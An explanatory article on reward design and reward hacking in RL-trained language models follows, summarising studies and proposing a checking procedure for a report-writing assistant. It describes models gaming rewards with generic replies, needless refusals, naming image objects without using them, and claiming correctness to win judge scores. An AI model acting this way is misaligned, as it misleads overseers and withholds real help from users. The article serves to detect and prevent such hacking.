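In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested weighted sums on models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. In the simplest reward, an answer to a harmless question earned 1.5 points if it was not a refusal, lost 0.01 points for each word, and gained 0.1 points if it had more than five words. Anyone could therefore work out before training that any six-word answer that isn't a refusal gets the highest score on a harmless question.

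Yao and colleagues used a much larger model to judge the results, and it classified 42.6% of the two-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking, such as generic replies and needless refusals. Adding points for words that appeared in a reference answer cut the rate to 25.5%. They then added points for naming objects in the image and a penalty for words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor the object list. The rate rose to 27.7%, and all four model sizes they tested showed increases, ranging from 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. They attribute this to answers that named objects without using them. With 320 test questions, an increase of that size could be chance for any one model, but chance is a less likely explanation for all four.

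On questions about charts, the researchers replaced the word matching with a model that judged whether the answer fitted the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check on it is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison also changed the task. The same model was the judge in training and measured hacking afterwards, so the measure was not independent.

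One of their diagnostics, which would be useful for any composite objective, measures how many of the answers whose training reward rose were hacking. In several settings, hacking was more common among these answers than among all answers, so the gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. Average quality can hide this. With the second reward, the largest model's average score rose by 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, but the judge rated 26.4% of its answers lower than before.

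### Thirty experts and a simple game

The most direct evidence on how well people design rewards comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, as they wrote a reward for a simple game. In the game, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The participants assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst, and the agent maximised the total of these numbers over time.

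For 53% of the participants, the best policy under their final reward did not solve the task for every placement of the food and water. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, which earns it 0.3 on most steps. If it also went for food, it would spend much of its time both hungry and thirsty, losing a point on each of those steps, because the walk can take nine steps and it becomes thirsty again after about ten on average. Most participants (83%) had judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up.

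The participants could see an independent measure, the number of steps without hunger, plotted on the screen. But each training run used only one random placement of the food and water, and people tried about four rewards on average, so a flawed reward could look sound in every run its designer saw.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them too closely to one algorithm or setting. That is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easiest placements. Participants counted as overfitting if an earlier reward did better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was only four steps per 200-step episode, so some of the 15 may have been counted by chance. In a larger and more convincing experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards by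 how well agents trained on them did, then changed how much the agent valued later rewards and ranked them again. The new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one.

### A procedure for the report-writing assistant

In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and only two had scored example runs. Scoring examples takes little effort, so the developer of the report-writing assistant should start with that. As in the edit test on medical answers, the developer takes 50 existing reports, makes one deliberate change to each and compares the composite scores before and after.

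| Edit | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Reverse the main finding | Fall a lot |
| Replace a real source with an invented one | Fall a lot |
| Add three paragraphs that are true but irrelevant | Fall slightly |
| Add a sentence claiming that every source has been checked | Stay the same |
| Reword the report without changing its meaning | Stay the same |

The last edit shows how much the judge's scores vary by chance. If another edit moves the score in the wrong direction by clearly more than this chance variation, the developer should fix the sub-scores before training.

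The developer can also ask people to rank whole reports and compare their ranking with the composite score's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns such a comparison into a single number, which helped participants in an 11-person study pick better rewards. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who used this number while tuning a reward produced more successful agents and reported 30% less mental effort.

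Next, the developer trains two small models that differ only in the aggregation rule, for example the mean and the geometric mean of the same three sub-scores, and compares them on the independent measure. If one does clearly better, the rule matters, but if both do badly, the sub-scores are the more likely cause. Repeating the better run with half and then double the weight on correctness shows how much the result depends on that weight, and a run with another training algorithm guards against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. Each comparison needs several random seeds.

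During training, the developer logs each sub-score separately and regularly asks readers to compare new reports with the untrained model's, without telling them which is which. The figures might look like this.

| Step | Correctness | Citation support | Brevity | Mean | Readers who prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 62% |
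| 200 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 58% |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 44% |

The mean rises throughout, but correctness starts to fall after step 100. If readers compare 200 pairs at each check, the drop from 62% to 58% could easily be chance, while the drop to 44% almost certainly isn't. The developer would therefore stop at step 300 and go back to the version saved at step 100. If the developer decides in advance how large a drop will end the run, a bad result is harder to explain away.

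People can't grade every checkpoint, so a model can do the more frequent checks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges, and the share of criteria that only the training judge passes. They also track the training reward to make sure a remedy isn't simply slowing learning.

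At each check, someone should also read the highest-scoring reports and those whose scores have risen most, because exploits are most likely to appear there. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that could give answers high scores for claiming to be correct, which a person would easily notice after reading a few. At one checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the checklist scores could no longer be used to distinguish between those answers.

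### When the check is also a proxy

Readers' preferences, physicians' criteria and a gold reward model are all proxies too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its experiment can't capture differences between the gold model's judgments and what people want. Separately trained judges can also disagree. In the science experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the untrained model with the one trained on the summed reward, without seeing a checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so a developer who consulted only one judge would have been confident in a conclusion that the other contradicted.

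An imperfect check is still useful if its mistakes differ from those of the composite objective. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and reading the reports they disagree on will often show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly between two language models, since both may give higher scores to long or confident answers.

A measure also becomes part of the objective if the developer consults it repeatedly. Suppose 20 saved versions of the assistant are equally good, and each one's reader rating has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the developer picks the version with the highest rating, that rating will be about 6.5 points too high on average. Picking a version this way is much weaker optimisation than training on the readers' ratings, but the optimisation gets stronger if the developer also rewrites the reward after every disappointing result.

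The developer can limit the damage by keeping two sets of prompts and readers, one for deciding when to stop and one for a single test of the final model. If that test leads to another round of changes, the second set is no longer independent and the developer needs a new one.
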